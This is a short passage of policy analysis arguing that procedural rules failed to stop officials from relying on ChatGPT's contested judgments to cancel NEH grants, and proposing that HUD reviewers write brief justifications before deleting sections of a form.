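The grants case shows the limits of procedural rules. Fox would have learned nothing new from a formal test, because he chose grants that staff had rated as unrelated to DEI and already knew that ChatGPT's answers contradicted theirs. McDonald would have learned from a label on the spreadsheet that much of it came from a chatbot he considered unsuitable for the job, but he had noticed bad reasons without a label and still left the decision to DOGE. No one enforced the rule that the decision belonged to NEH until a court did so more than a year later.

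HUD could have improved its form by requiring reviewers to write a sentence or two in their own words before deleting a section. At five minutes each, this would have added at most 90 hours to the whole exercise. Reviewers could still have written carelessly, but deleting a section would no longer have been so much easier than keeping one. M-25-21 does not require this, and neither ACUS nor Public Citizen specifically asks for it.
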